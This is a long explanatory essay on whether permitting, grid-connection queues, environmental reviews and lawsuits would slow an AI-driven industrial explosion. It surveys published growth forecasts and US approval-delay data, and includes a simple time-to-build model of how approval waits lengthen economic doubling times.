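Vasco Grilo, who reposted Forethought's interview on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2026, thought that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". He did not elaborate, but the calculations support his view. The von Neumann rate is by definition a maximum, which people would reach only if they reinvested everything, directed it to the right industries and let every project go ahead.

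Binder would probably answer that his figure is conservative, since it assumes 2017 production methods and no new technology. That is a good answer to doubts about whether machines could reproduce so fast, but it doesn't address whether people would let them. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he argues that economists who expect slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. They could instead be predicting that it will happen but governments will let companies build only slowly.

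Binder does consider political refusal in his magazine article, but argues that some country would always allow the robots. He calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That argument works for a one-time delay, but approvals could delay every doubling. At 1.2 years per doubling, ten doublings take 12 years. If approvals added a year to each doubling, they would take 22 years.

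## How experts weigh regulation outside the models

The main growth models have no term for permission to build, so any view on how much it matters has to come from judgment. Researchers have argued about regulation in prose, and some have put probabilities on explosive growth. They mostly discuss rules about AI itself and mention planning permission only in passing.

### Regulation as one of nine objections

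Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine arguments against explosive growth and rate how likely each one is to block it. They rate regulation "unlikely", meaning a probability of 10% to 33%. Four other arguments get the same rating, including slow automation and the difficulty of making AI do what people intend. The remaining four, such as fundamental physical limits, are rated "very unlikely", meaning 1% to 10%.

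They consider three kinds of rule. Governments could restrict large training runs or make them more expensive, much as they treat nuclear power. They could keep AI out of certain settings, such as courtrooms, or hospitals unless a human supervises it. They could also interpret intellectual property law so strictly that developers lose access to training data. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the review, also lists a ban on uncertified systems performing particular tasks.

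Such rules might work because AI's performance depends heavily on computation and data. A training run of more than about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations needs so much hardware that a government could probably detect it. Large, visible failures of AI systems might also frighten people into supporting strict rules.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that the rules would last. Better algorithms and cheaper chips let more people train a capable system each year, and the human brain shows that human-level performance is possible with very little energy and data. Enforcing a ban could eventually require monitoring almost everyone. Governments would also have strong economic and military reasons to relax it. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect AI regulation to be more like nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons imperfectly, than like the regulation of nuclear energy.

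Their main historical example is England's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that technical knowledge is hard to contain, but weaker evidence that construction is hard to stop, because a power plant can't be built in secret and needs the local council's approval. Nuclear energy may be the better comparison for a robot factory after all, since a reactor also needs a site and a license.

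A ban on AI in particular occupations would have to cover a large share of all work to prevent explosive growth. In one pessimistic calculation, people still do a quarter of all tasks, and plentiful AI output is a poor substitute for what those tasks produce. World output still rises eightfold once AI does the rest, which is growth of about 30% a year if spread over eight years.

None of these rules concerns permission to build, and the review considers land only as a physical quantity. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land, so they could expand more than sixtyfold before running out of room. The calculation leaves out whether landowners and councils would agree to this.

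They could also have considered approval delays when discussing investment. They conclude that delays in adding physical capital would not prevent explosive growth if the world's capital stock could grow by 30% a year. China's economy has grown by about 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% at its fastest, so the world would only have to double China's best rate, with help from AI. But Forethought describes China as one of the countries with more permissive regulation, so its record may be a poor guide to what councils and courts elsewhere would allow.

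If the nine objections were independent, the ratings would imply a 9% to 57% chance that none of them succeeded. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they are correlated, because very capable AI would help people get around several obstacles at once. They put the chance of explosive growth this century at 33% to 66% if AI able to replace human workers arrives this century. Regulation is part of this correlation. They think governments would find AI easier to restrict if it turned out to be less valuable than expected, so strict rules would be most likely when AI would have added least to growth anyway.

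Their view seems to have changed little between versions. Epoch AI's summary, which introduced the paper, puts the odds at "perhaps slightly better than even" and counts regulation among the strongest objections. The July 2024 revision puts them at "about as likely as not" and still rates regulation unlikely to be decisive.

### What Clancy and Besiroglu disagreed about

Planning permission comes up in *The Great Inflection*, a debate between Tamay Besiroglu and Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, that the magazine *Asterisk* published in June 2023. They discussed what would happen if AI could do most or all of the work that people do now. They kept the usual tenfold threshold for explosive growth but required the growth to last at least a decade. Besiroglu gave such growth a 65% chance, and Clancy gave it 10% to 20%.

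Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks", several of them legal, to slow AI's spread through the economy. Builders need planning permission and environmental assessments, new drugs need clinical trials, autonomous aircraft need clearance from the aviation regulator, and doctors, lawyers, plumbers and cosmetologists need licenses. He expects governments to adapt these rules to advanced AI eventually, but slowly, because many changes must go through democratic policymaking. He mentions future rules on AI itself as a further problem but doesn't discuss them in detail.

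Besiroglu's answer mostly concerns those future rules. He says the cost of training a given AI system falls by roughly 60% a year, so hobbyists will be able to afford today's largest training runs in about ten years. (At that rate, a $100 million run would cost about $10,000 after ten years.) This is a reasonable argument against relying on limits to training, but people with powerful models would still need permits to build physical plants such as steelworks.

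His other arguments also apply to construction. The gains from AI could be so large that people would find ways to remove or bypass the rules. He also raises the possibility that AI could weaken democracy and let those who profit from AI write the rules. If human labor lost most of its value, workers would have less influence. Governments could automate the suppression of protest, and companies could put data centers far from cities, where they would be harder for saboteurs to reach.

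Clancy points out that this reasoning assumes AI will already be very powerful. If shortages of data or slow experiments held AI back, it wouldn't generate the wealth or political upheaval that is supposed to remove the rules. This is a good objection, but it is weaker against forecasts such as Binder's, which start from an economy that machines can already run.

Neither Besiroglu nor Clancy gives regulation its own probability, so the debate doesn't directly show how much of the gap between their estimates is due to regulation. A rough calculation suggests that regulation can't explain the whole gap. For it to account for the difference between Besiroglu's 65% and Clancy's 10% to 20%, Clancy would have to believe that rules would prevent explosive growth in about 70% to 85% of the cases in which Besiroglu expects it. Clancy doesn't believe this, and says that no single bottleneck would be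 enough.

In Clancy's account, regulation holds back some industries, while scarce materials, missing data or the time that experiments take hold back others. Industries without such obstacles might progress explosively, but their products would become cheap and make up a shrinking share of GDP. On this view, how much of the slowdown is due to regulation depends on what else holds an industry back. Faster permits would help an industry that also lacked trained robots much less than one that lacked only permits.

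Much of the remaining disagreement is about economics rather than politics. Clancy notes that American growth per person stayed at about 2% a year through a century of automation, and he distrusts economic models applied so far outside past experience. Besiroglu thinks AI differs from earlier machines because it could take over nearly all tasks within a few decades. By the end he considers any probability of explosive growth from 25% to 75% defensible. His own estimate of 65% falls just inside the range he and Erdil gave in their review, although the two definitions of explosive growth differ slightly.

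### Hammond's objection to the method

Samuel Hammond shares Clancy's distrust of the models. In his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, he calls the reports by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu useful as thought experiments but limited in method. Small changes in the assumed returns to capital and research determine whether growth in their models explodes or levels off, and economists have only measured those returns in economies growing at ordinary rates. He thinks fitting such a model to historical data is often little more than drawing a curve.

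This is a serious problem for precise forecasts, but it doesn't justify confidence in slow growth, because slow-growth forecasts also rely on measurements from economies without AI workers. Hammond still expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but struggles to imagine growth of 30% a year lasting.

His point about institutions is more directly relevant to permits. He argues that forecasters who expect growth to overcome regulation are implicitly predicting "massive property rights violations" and a change of institutional regime, because existing institutions can't handle that much economic activity. He also thinks China's growth is a poor precedent, because China started from a much lower base.

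The claim about property rights goes too far. A legislature can lawfully abolish a permit requirement, and a company can pay landowners enough that they want to sell. But Hammond is right that a forecast of yearly doubling includes a prediction about politics, which its author should defend separately. That defense needs evidence about how governments behave, which a growth equation doesn't contain.

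### What economists and forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey on the subject. It collected numerical forecasts for the United States between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average.

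They forecast annual GDP growth over the five years leading up to 2030 and to 2050, first on their own expectations and then under three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does so as cheaply and reliably as they do. Economists gave that scenario a 14% chance on average. These are the median growth forecasts:

| Group | Own expectations, 2030 | Own expectations, 2050 | Rapid AI progress, 2030 | Rapid AI progress, 2050 |
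|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Even the AI experts' 5.3% is far below 30%. But economists were much less certain about the rapid scenario. Their median 80% range for growth around 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

The researchers told respondents to consider that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay the use of AI. The forecasts therefore include whatever delay each person had in mind, but the researchers did not ask how long it would be. In their written reasons, economists most often cited the slow and uneven spread of new technology, recalling that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Karger and colleagues report policy responses among the other reasons.

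The Forecasting Research Institute's survey report, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists political instability alongside trade wars and an aging population as a drag on growth. Some economists also argued that power plants, data centers and robot factories take many years to build. They may have been thinking partly of approval delays, but the published themes don't separate the causes of slow construction, so we can't tell from the survey how much economists think permits matter.

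Respondents did estimate the effect of one restriction on AI, a tax of $50 per megawatt-hour on heavy users of electricity for AI. The median economist expected it to make no difference to GDP growth in 2030, even with rapid AI progress. But the result applies only to a modest added cost, and none of the six policies in the survey would have changed the wait for a permit.

In the combined forecasts of economists and AI experts for growth around 2050, about 69% of the variation came from each person's own uncertainty within a scenario, 26% from disagreement between people imagining the same scenario, and only about 5% from the difference between rapid progress and the two slower scenarios. Views about regulation and everything else that affects how the economy uses AI would fall within the first two parts. The 5% probably understates how much AI's abilities matter, because the scenarios describe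 2030, and a world with slow progress until then could still have very advanced AI by 2050.

These economists may not be typical of their profession. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey. They adjusted the economists' results for experience and location, which made little difference, but they couldn't adjust for the traits that make someone willing to spend a working day on such questions.

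Opinion may also have shifted since then. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, a July 2026 newsletter, reports that more than 200 experts, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Some of the signers were economists who had been skeptical. But "could" is compatible with a low probability, and signing the letter didn't commit anyone to a growth rate or to a view on whether regulation would slow the transformation.

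### Why one probability hides the length of a delay

Suppose that AI could eventually raise world output a hundredfold, and that this would take 15 years without any new obstacles. Rules could affect it in very different ways, but a forecaster who is asked whether regulation will block explosive growth this century can only answer yes or no:

| Effect of the rules | Average yearly growth during the rise | Does regulation block explosive growth? |
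|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | No |
| The rise starts 20 years later | 36% | No, if it still starts in time |
| The rise takes 50 years instead of 15 | 10% | Yes |
| A permanent worldwide ban | No rise | Yes |

Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance that regulation blocks explosive growth at 10% to 33%. A 20-year postponement would matter enormously to anyone alive at the time, but it doesn't count as blocking, because explosive growth still happens. A slower rise that still makes the world a hundred times richer does count, just as a permanent ban would. Their estimate is therefore compatible with a much higher chance of long delays. They accept that regulation may delay AI's economic impact, but doubt that it could spread the impact over enough decades to keep growth near its historical rate.

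They also list the length of such delays as an open question. They ask how delays vary with a technology's value, and whether governments have often blocked very valuable innovations for many decades. They found few precedents, because hardly any past technology could have raised output tenfold.

Expert judgment can still show which obstacles informed people take seriously, and it will soon be possible to check the forecasts for 2030. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody has a track record on explosive growth. A more useful survey would ask how many years approval would add to a typical factory or power plant, and how fast the number of approvals could grow each year. Forecasters could put both answers directly into a model like Binder's and compare the first with how long projects take today.

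## How long permits, grid connections and lawsuits take

Estimating how much approvals would slow a takeoff requires knowing how long they take now. In American records, a project that needs a full federal environmental review typically waits more than two years for it. A new power plant typically starts operating about five years after its developer asks to connect to the grid. Binder tested construction lags of up to two years. But the waits for review and grid connection overlap, and regulation causes only part of them.

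### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they build, fund or approve it. If the effects are likely to be significant, the agency writes an environmental impact statement, publishes a draft for comment and responds to the comments. Opponents who think the study is inadequate can sue, and a judge can stop the project until the agency corrects the study.

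The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 statements. The council, a White House office that oversees NEPA, measures the time from an agency's public notice that it is starting a statement to the final version. The median was 3.6 years for statements finished in 2019 and 2.2 years for those finished in 2024.

Agencies finished 542 of the 1,903 statements (28%) within two years, but 15 took between 13 and 14 years. Such long reviews pull up the average. From 2021 to 2024, the median time to the agency's formal decision was 2.5 years and the average was 3.8 years. That decision usually follows the final statement by about three months. The median describes a typical project, but the slowest review matters more for a group of factories that all depend on one new power line.

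In 2023, Congress set a two-year deadline for environmental impact statements. About 59% of those finished in 2024 took longer, but agencies had started all of the late ones before the deadline existed. The European Union's revised Renewable Energy Directive, also from 2023, generally gives authorities two years to decide on an onshore wind or solar farm, or one year in areas that a country has set aside for them. Time spent on lawsuits doesn't count toward either European limit. Europe and the United States therefore aim for similar times, but legal limits don't show how long decisions actually take.

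How long a review takes depends heavily on the type of project. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) examined 355 projects for which agencies finished environmental impact statements between 2010 and mid-2018. Reviews averaged 2.1 years for pipelines, 2.4 for solar plants, 3.6 for wind farms, 3.8 for transmission lines and 9.6 for new highways.

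Bennon and Wilson think money is part of the reason pipelines and highways differ. Environmental complexity alone probably doesn't explain it, since both cross long stretches of land. Private investors lose money while they wait, so they finish the study quickly and accept the risk of a lawsuit. Public highway agencies have less to lose from delay and may keep revising their studies to make them harder to challenge. A company in a hurry to build robot factories would presumably behave more like the pipeline developers.

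In the same data, reviews averaged 7.0 years for four coal mines, 4.6 years for four other mines and 6.3 years for two nuclear projects. These averages are only rough because the samples are so small, but mining could be a serious bottleneck for an industrial explosion, which would need far more metal than today's economy uses.

Reviews were once much shorter. Bennon and Wilson recount that state highway departments drafted 423 statements in the summer of 1971, most of them under 15 pages. Congress hadn't specified what a statement should contain, and later court rulings did much to expand the requirements. The length of a review is therefore a legal and political choice that governments could reverse.

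About 99% of federal environmental reviews are briefer assessments or exemptions for routine actions, not full environmental impact statements. At the Department of Energy, assessments averaged 13 months between 2003 and 2012, compared with 33 months for full statements. The Department of Transportation reports an average of 9.6 months, but this covers only assessments it both started and finished between 2021 and 2023, so it leaves out any that took longer than three years. A factory on private land that needs no federal money or permit does not need a NEPA review, though it may still need state and local approval.

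### Grid connections

Large power plants and large factories have to wait in a queue while the grid operator studies their connection. The studies lead to an interconnection agreement, a contract that sets out the terms and who pays for any grid upgrades.

*Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink et al., 2025), a yearly survey from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, compiles grid connection queue records covering about 97% of American generating capacity. The median plant finished in 2024 had taken 55 months from connection request to commercial operation, up from 36 months in 2015 and 22 months in 2008. Among plants finished since 2010, the median was 18 months for those under 5 megawatts and 56 months for those over 200 megawatts.

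The laboratory published its next edition in July 2026. In that edition, the median time to an agreement was well over three years in 2025 and the median time to operation was more than five, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities. Advanced Energy United (2026), an industry association, reports a median of 60 months in the queue, up from 20 months in 2005.

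Most projects that enter the queue never operate. Developers submitted 19,510 requests between 2000 and 2019. By the end of 2024, they had withdrawn 72% of them, and only 19% had led to working plants. Developers even withdrew 36% of the projects for which they had signed connection agreements between 2000 and 2021. Withdrawals also slow other projects, because the grid operator may have to repeat the studies for those further back in the queue. The remaining developers may have to pay more for upgrades.

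Grid operators appear to have limited capacity to approve connection requests. Yearly requests rose sharply from 2013 to 2023, and waits lengthened. In 2022 PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, paused reviews of new requests until 2026 to work through its backlog. In January 2025 federal regulators let MISO, the Midwestern grid operator, cap the total size of its queue.

The number of projects approved each year can grow, though. In Texas, which has the most complete records, the number of agreements with a known date rose from 56 in 2018 to 123 in 2024, an average of about 14% a year. The total capacity of the approved plants probably grew faster, because proposed plants also became larger. The Texas operator might have been able to approve more than it did, but an industry that doubled every year would need approvals to grow by 100% a year.

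Grid operators in Texas, California and two other regions each signed a record volume of connection agreements in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that the national queue had shrunk to 1,919 gigawatts by the end of June 2026 and that waits were getting shorter. But much of the shrinkage came from withdrawals, and a shorter queue doesn't necessarily mean operators can process more projects.

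### Long transmission lines

Few transmission lines go through a full federal environmental review, but those that do tend to be long. *Contextualizing electric transmission permitting* (Manitius, Cavert and Kelly, 2024) compared 947 new American lines that entered service between 2010 and 2020 with 33 lines that went through a full review during that decade. The reviewed lines were equivalent to 3.5% of the new lines by number but 26% by length.

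Reviews of the power lines took a median of 3.7 years and an average of 4.3, ranging from 1 to 11 years. Each extra 100 miles of line was associated with almost five more months of review. The longest review was for a 290-mile line between Oregon and Idaho. The developer proposed it in 2007, the review began in 2008, and the last federal decision came in 2019. In March 2024 the line still wasn't carrying power.

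The data also show roughly how long the remaining work takes. For 15 lines with a known completion year, the median time from the last federal decision to completion was about three years, and most lines took between two and four.

Developing a line takes much longer than these two stages together. The R Street Institute's *State Permitting Challenges* gives a range of 5 to 20 years, with an average of over 10 since 2005. *How Grid Projects Get Stuck* (2024), from an MIT research center, describes three long-distance lines by different developers that each took roughly 15 years to reach construction. Much of the extra time goes to planning the route, winning state approvals and settling who will pay. R Street finds it hard to separate the effect of permits from those of planning and dividing the costs.

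Texas built its Competitive Renewable Energy Zones, a network of lines connecting windy areas to cities, much faster. S&P Global (2025) dates the proposal to 2005 and completion to 2013. Planners involved the public early in exchange for shorter permitting and review, so building quickly doesn't always require less consultation. In Maine, a ballot initiative and lawsuits delayed a 145-mile line from Canada by about two years.

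### Lawsuits

The rate of environmental lawsuits depends on which projects are counted. Ruple and Race (2020), in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, found that opponents challenged only about one in 450 NEPA decisions in court. Bennon and Wilson found lawsuits against 28% of the large infrastructure projects they studied, with rates of 64% for solar plants and about half for pipelines. The results are compatible because Ruple and Race include many routine decisions that nobody has much reason to contest. Bennon and Wilson's figure is the better guide for a large power plant or pipeline.

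The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors permitting reform, studied 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022 in *Understanding NEPA Litigation*. On average, 4.2 years passed between publication of the environmental review and the end of the appeal. About 39% of cases ended within three years of publication, and 16% took six years or more. Agencies won about 80% of the cases, so most of these lawsuits took years without overturning the agency's decision.

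Appeals are only the second stage of litigation, and many cases never get that far, as the environmental law blog Legal Planet objected. The Breakthrough Institute then extended its data to more than 1,400 cases, including those that ended in the lower courts. *The Procedural Hangover*, a paper from the institute, found that the median project spent one year and seven months in legal proceedings, and 7% spent more than six years. Energy projects took longer, with a median of three years from final agency approval to final court decision.

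In *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (Legal Planet, 2025), the legal scholar Eric Biber points out that the new data still leave out cases without a reported ruling. If those cases settle quickly, even the institute's figures overstate how long the typical lawsuit takes. He nevertheless considers its analysis of case lengths useful.

Construction can continue during a lawsuit unless a judge issues an injunction to stop it, so a three-year lawsuit doesn't necessarily delay a project by three years. Bennon and Wilson cite a government survey that counted an average of 115 NEPA lawsuits a year from 2001 to 2013, but only 32 injunctions. Some developers may still wait for a ruling before they risk their money.

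Resources' *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects* examines 48 wind and solar projects that had full environmental reviews. Twenty faced lawsuits, which helped end three projects and significantly delayed six more. Among the projects that survived, those with lawsuits took about as long after the review as those without. With so few projects, the comparison could easily miss a delay of several months, but it offers little evidence that a typical lawsuit adds years.

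Bennon and Wilson also found that projects with lawsuits were more likely to be cancelled, so for some projects a lawsuit may work more like a refusal than a delay. This doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the cancellations, since weak or unpopular projects may attract more lawsuits. The threat of a lawsuit can also cause delay when nobody sues, by encouraging agencies to write longer studies.

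### Data centers and chip factories

Good figures for data centers are harder to find, partly because American data centers often need local approval rather than federal review. The International Energy Agency estimates one to three years for a data center but gives no separate figure for local land-use approval.

Approval times for wind and solar farms are a rough guide to those for data centers. *New Data Illuminates Renewable Energy Project Timelines in Texas* (Resources for the Future, 2026) reports that local approval takes an average of 8.2 months in Massachusetts and that state approval elsewhere takes about a year. If data centers face similar waits, an approval that goes smoothly takes much less time than a new power line. The comparison would be a poor guide where residents object strongly.

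For American chip factories, VerWey's average of 918 days in the 2010s leaves out permitting before construction.

### What the durations leave out

Waits for permission can overlap with each other and with construction. For example, a developer can apply for a grid connection while an agency reviews the site.

Applicants also cause some of the delay. The Council on Environmental Quality doesn't subtract pauses from its figures, even when the applicant asked for one or ran out of money. Equipment shortages can also look like regulatory delay, because queue records show when a plant signed its agreement and when it started operating, but not whether it spent a year waiting for a transformer or a permit.

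Other gaps make the waits look shorter than they are. The council's data begin with the public notice, after developers may have spent years preparing an application. They also exclude reviews that agencies canceled, and Rand and colleagues' figures for time to operation include only completed plants. So neither median rises when a developer gives up after eight years or never proposes a project because the wait looks too long.

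Data sorted by completion year are also misleading when applications are growing quickly. Suppose half of all applications take one year and half take three, so the true average is two years. If the number of applications doubles every year, four-fifths of the approvals in any given year are fast cases, because the slow cases come from the much smaller group that applied three years earlier. The average for that year's approvals is then 1.4 years. An industrial explosion could therefore make permit offices look faster even if they took as long as before. Following everyone who applied in a given year, including those still waiting, would avoid the problem. The council recommends this kind of analysis for measuring the effects of recent reforms.

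### How much of the wait is due to permits

A few comparisons come closer to separating the causes of delay. California's utility regulator, the CPUC, compared transmission projects that needed its permits with those that didn't. Among projects that the state's grid operator had approved, 41 that didn't need a permit ran an average of 5.4 years late, while ten that did ran 5.2 to 5.5 years late, depending on the type of permit. The regulator took 2.5 to 3.9 years to approve the permits, but the utilities had taken four to almost six years to apply for them.

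This suggests that permits were not the main reason these projects were late, but permits could still have added time that planners allowed for when they set the original dates. Among projects outside the grid operator's process, a group of ten that needed permits ran 2.2 years late, compared with 0.8 years for 233 exempt projects.

Texas provides another test because it has no uniform permitting process for wind and solar farms. Resources for the Future traced 76 large projects built there between 2018 and 2025. The median time from the first official step to full operation was 40 months for wind and 42 months for solar, about 40% faster than on federal land. If that means 40% less time, the same projects would take almost six years on federal land. The difference of more than two years is only a rough estimate of the delay from the federal process, because projects on federal land may also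 be larger or more remote.

Even in Texas, where permitting is light, the typical project takes about three and a half years, and only 12% of projects started operating within two. The slowest ones often spent a long time before construction assembling land leases, winning tax breaks and negotiating road use. These steps depend on agreement from landowners and county officials, so faster construction robots wouldn't shorten them.

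The Texas grid operator also reaches agreements sooner. Rand and colleagues report an average of about 23 months from request to agreement since 2010, compared with 35 months for similar requests elsewhere. Texas connects plants without first making all the upgrades that other operators might require, and limits the plants' output when lines are overloaded. Developers can connect earlier but are less certain how much power they can sell.

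Delays also continue after approval. Resources found that 11 of 24 solar projects and 6 of 14 wind projects took more than four years to start operating after the federal government's final decision. Financial problems caused some of this delay, and the wait for a grid connection probably added to it. In California, solar plants finished since 2018 typically started operating more than four years after their connection agreements were signed. Rand and colleagues attribute this largely to finding buyers for the power, getting other permits and waiting for transmission lines.

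The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that defends environmental regulation, concludes from its own review that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay. The evidence fits this fairly well, but it doesn't show that permissions as a whole are unimportant, because they also include grid agreements, state approvals and landowners' consent.

In the table below, "building" often includes other waits, because few records isolate the physical work. The two columns can overlap.

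| Project | Permission | Building | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project with a full federal environmental review | 2.2 years (median, 2024) | Varies | Council on Environmental Quality |
| Solar plant with a full federal review | 2.4 years (average) | Over 4 years for 11 of 24 projects | Bennon and Wilson; Resources |
| Wind farm with a full federal review | 3.6 years (average) | Over 4 years for 6 of 14 projects | Bennon and Wilson; Resources |
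| Power plant connecting to the grid | Over 3 years to an agreement (median, 2025) | 2.9 years from agreement to operation (median, 2024) | American Public Power Association; Rand and colleagues |
| Transmission line with a full federal review | 3.7 years (median) | About 3 years (median of 15 lines) | Manitius and colleagues |
| Wind or solar farm in Texas | About 7 months for local tax approval (average) | 3.3 to 3.5 years for the whole project (median) | Resources for the Future |
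| Mine | 4.6 to 7.0 years (averages, eight mines) | No comparable figure | Bennon and Wilson |
| Nuclear project | 6.3 years (average of two) | No comparable figure | Bennon and Wilson |
| American chip factory | No comparable figure | 2.5 years (average, 2010s) | VerWey |
| Data center, without new grid infrastructure | No separate figure | 1 to 3 years | International Energy Agency |

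## What an approval delay does to a doubling time

In the United States, a full federal review typically takes a little over two years, a new power plant takes about four and a half years from its grid request to operation, and a long transmission line can take ten years or more. A small model gives a rough idea of how such delays would affect an economy whose machines build more machines. The model is this reference's own illustration, not a published forecast, but its central equation is standard in economics.

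### The delay equation

Suppose that capital reproduces at a rate *r* of 0.8 a year, meaning that factories, robots and power plants make new capital each year worth 80% of the existing stock, after replacing what wears out. (Binder's figure for round-the-clock operation, before construction lags, is 0.79.) If new capital starts producing immediately, the economy grows at rate *r* and doubles every 0.87 years.

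Now suppose that new capital starts producing only after a wait of *T* years. The factories that open today are the ones that companies committed to *T* years ago, when the economy was smaller. If the economy grows at a continuous rate *g*, it was then exp(−*gT*) times its present size, so

*g* = *r* × exp(−*gT*)

Binder's adjustment for construction lags has the same form. We can solve the equation by trial and error. For a two-year wait, a guess of 0.35 gives 0.40 on the right-hand side and a guess of 0.40 gives 0.36, so the solution is about 0.38.

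| Wait before new capital produces | Growth rate *g* | Growth over a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 123% | 0.87 years |
| Half a year | 0.59 | 81% | 1.2 years |
| Two years | 0.38 | 46% | 1.8 years |
| Four and a half years | 0.25 | 29% | 2.7 years |
| Ten years | 0.16 | 17% | 4.3 years |

A wait of about 4.25 years reduces growth to 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth. A typical new American power plant waits slightly longer than that, so if every factory waited as long, growth in physical output would be just under the threshold.

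The doubling time rises more slowly than the approval delay. If the delay is longer than about 1.7 years, the economy doubles before a project started today opens, because projects started in earlier years keep opening.

A long wait for approval also removes most of the benefit of machines that reproduce faster. If robots and factories reproduced ten times as fast, the economy would double about once a month with no wait, but only every 1.2 years with a wait of four and a half years. That is no faster than it would double with the original machines and a wait of half a year.

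The table applies the same wait to everything, but a robot that goes into an existing building may need no permit. If structures make up half of all capital and only they wait four and a half years, the growth rate solves

*g* × (0.5 + 0.5 × exp(4.5*g*)) = 0.8

and the economy doubles every 2.2 years. This assumes that companies order the machines late enough for them to arrive when the building is ready. Exempting half of all capital saves only half a year per doubling, because the economy still needs both halves.

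*Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025), a mathematical survey, contains the same equation and interprets its solution as the highest growth rate the economy can reach. The survey traces the underlying model to 1935 work by the economist Michał Kalecki. *Endogenous growth and time-to-build* (Bambi, 2008) analyzes a version without politics or permits and proves that the economy has only one steady growth path, which it approaches in oscillations.

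Those oscillations matter at the start of a takeoff, when few projects may be under way. If the wait is four and a half years and no projects are in progress, nothing new opens until the wait ends. New capital then arrives at 80% of the original stock each year, so the first doubling takes 5.75 years in total. The next three take about 2.5, 3.0 and 2.6 years, as the doubling time settles toward 2.7 years. Someone who measured only the first doubling would expect much slower growth than what followed.

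### Which average to use

Real delays vary in length, and growth depends on that variation as well as on the average. In an appendix to their review, Erdil and Besiroglu model a delay in which some investment becomes working capital almost immediately and some takes much longer. When the average delay equals 1/*r* (15 months at *r* = 0.8), growth falls to about 62% of its rate without delay, compared with 57% for a fixed delay of the same length.

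The gap widens as delays lengthen. When delays vary around an average of four and a half years, the formula gives a doubling time of 2.1 years, compared with 2.7 years when every project waits the same time. The quick projects start reproducing early and make up for some of the slow ones. This helps only if the quick projects can run without the slow ones. For example, a factory that is ready after six months can't operate until its power line is built, which may take ten years.

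Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the effect "can be safely ignored", since they are much less certain about the other inputs to their calculation. That is reasonable for their question, which is whether growth would pass 30% a year. In their version, growth still reaches about 38% a year with an average delay of four and a half years. But the doubling time is well over twice what it would be without a delay, which matters a great deal for forecasting dates.

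Averages that count every project equally are also too low for a growth model, because larger projects tend to wait longer. *Time-to-Plan Lags for Commercial Construction Projects* (Millar, Oliner and Sichel, 2012) found that American commercial projects spent an average of 17 months in planning, or more than 28 months when weighted by construction cost. The weighted figure is the right one for a growth model, which tracks capital rather than the number of buildings.

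### Waiting before the money is spent

So far, the model has treated a permit wait like a construction lag, as if materials had already been bought and sat unused throughout. But companies usually wait for a permit before they spend most of the money. *Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Christiano and Todd, 1996) reports that the planning phase, which includes permits, takes about a third of the time from a project's conception to its completion but accounts for only a small part of its cost. The paper cites an older set of major industrial projects that took 22 months on average, including seven months before construction began.

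The timing of spending changes long-run growth, not just the path toward it. *Time-to-build, growth and welfare* (Fernández Casillas and Ruiz Andújar, 2001) showed this for a similar model. To see how much, suppose the four and a half years consist of a four-year permit wait and an average construction lag of half a year. Companies file four years ahead and pay part of the cost then, perhaps for land and engineering. They pay the rest once they have the permit.

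| Share of cost paid at filing | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 years |
| 5% | 1.4 years |
| 20% | 1.8 years |
| All of it | 2.7 years |

If companies can file early and cheaply, a four-year permit wait adds only a few months to each doubling. This is the best argument for leaving permits out of a growth model, but it holds only if companies know years ahead how much they will want to build.

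In an economy growing at the full rate of 0.8, annual building increases about 37-fold in four and a half years. A company that builds 10 factories this year would have to apply now for the roughly 370 it would build four and a half years later. It would have to choose sites for them and persuade officials that the applications were serious, even though it could then afford to build only a small fraction of them.

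Developers would also abandon some of those projects. Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein (2024), in *On Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags*, followed about 260,000 American projects, mostly apartments, offices, hotels, shops and warehouses. Developers abandoned roughly 40% of them by value during planning, but completed 99% of those that reached construction. At that rate of abandonment, the filings would have to cover about 61 times current building instead of 37.

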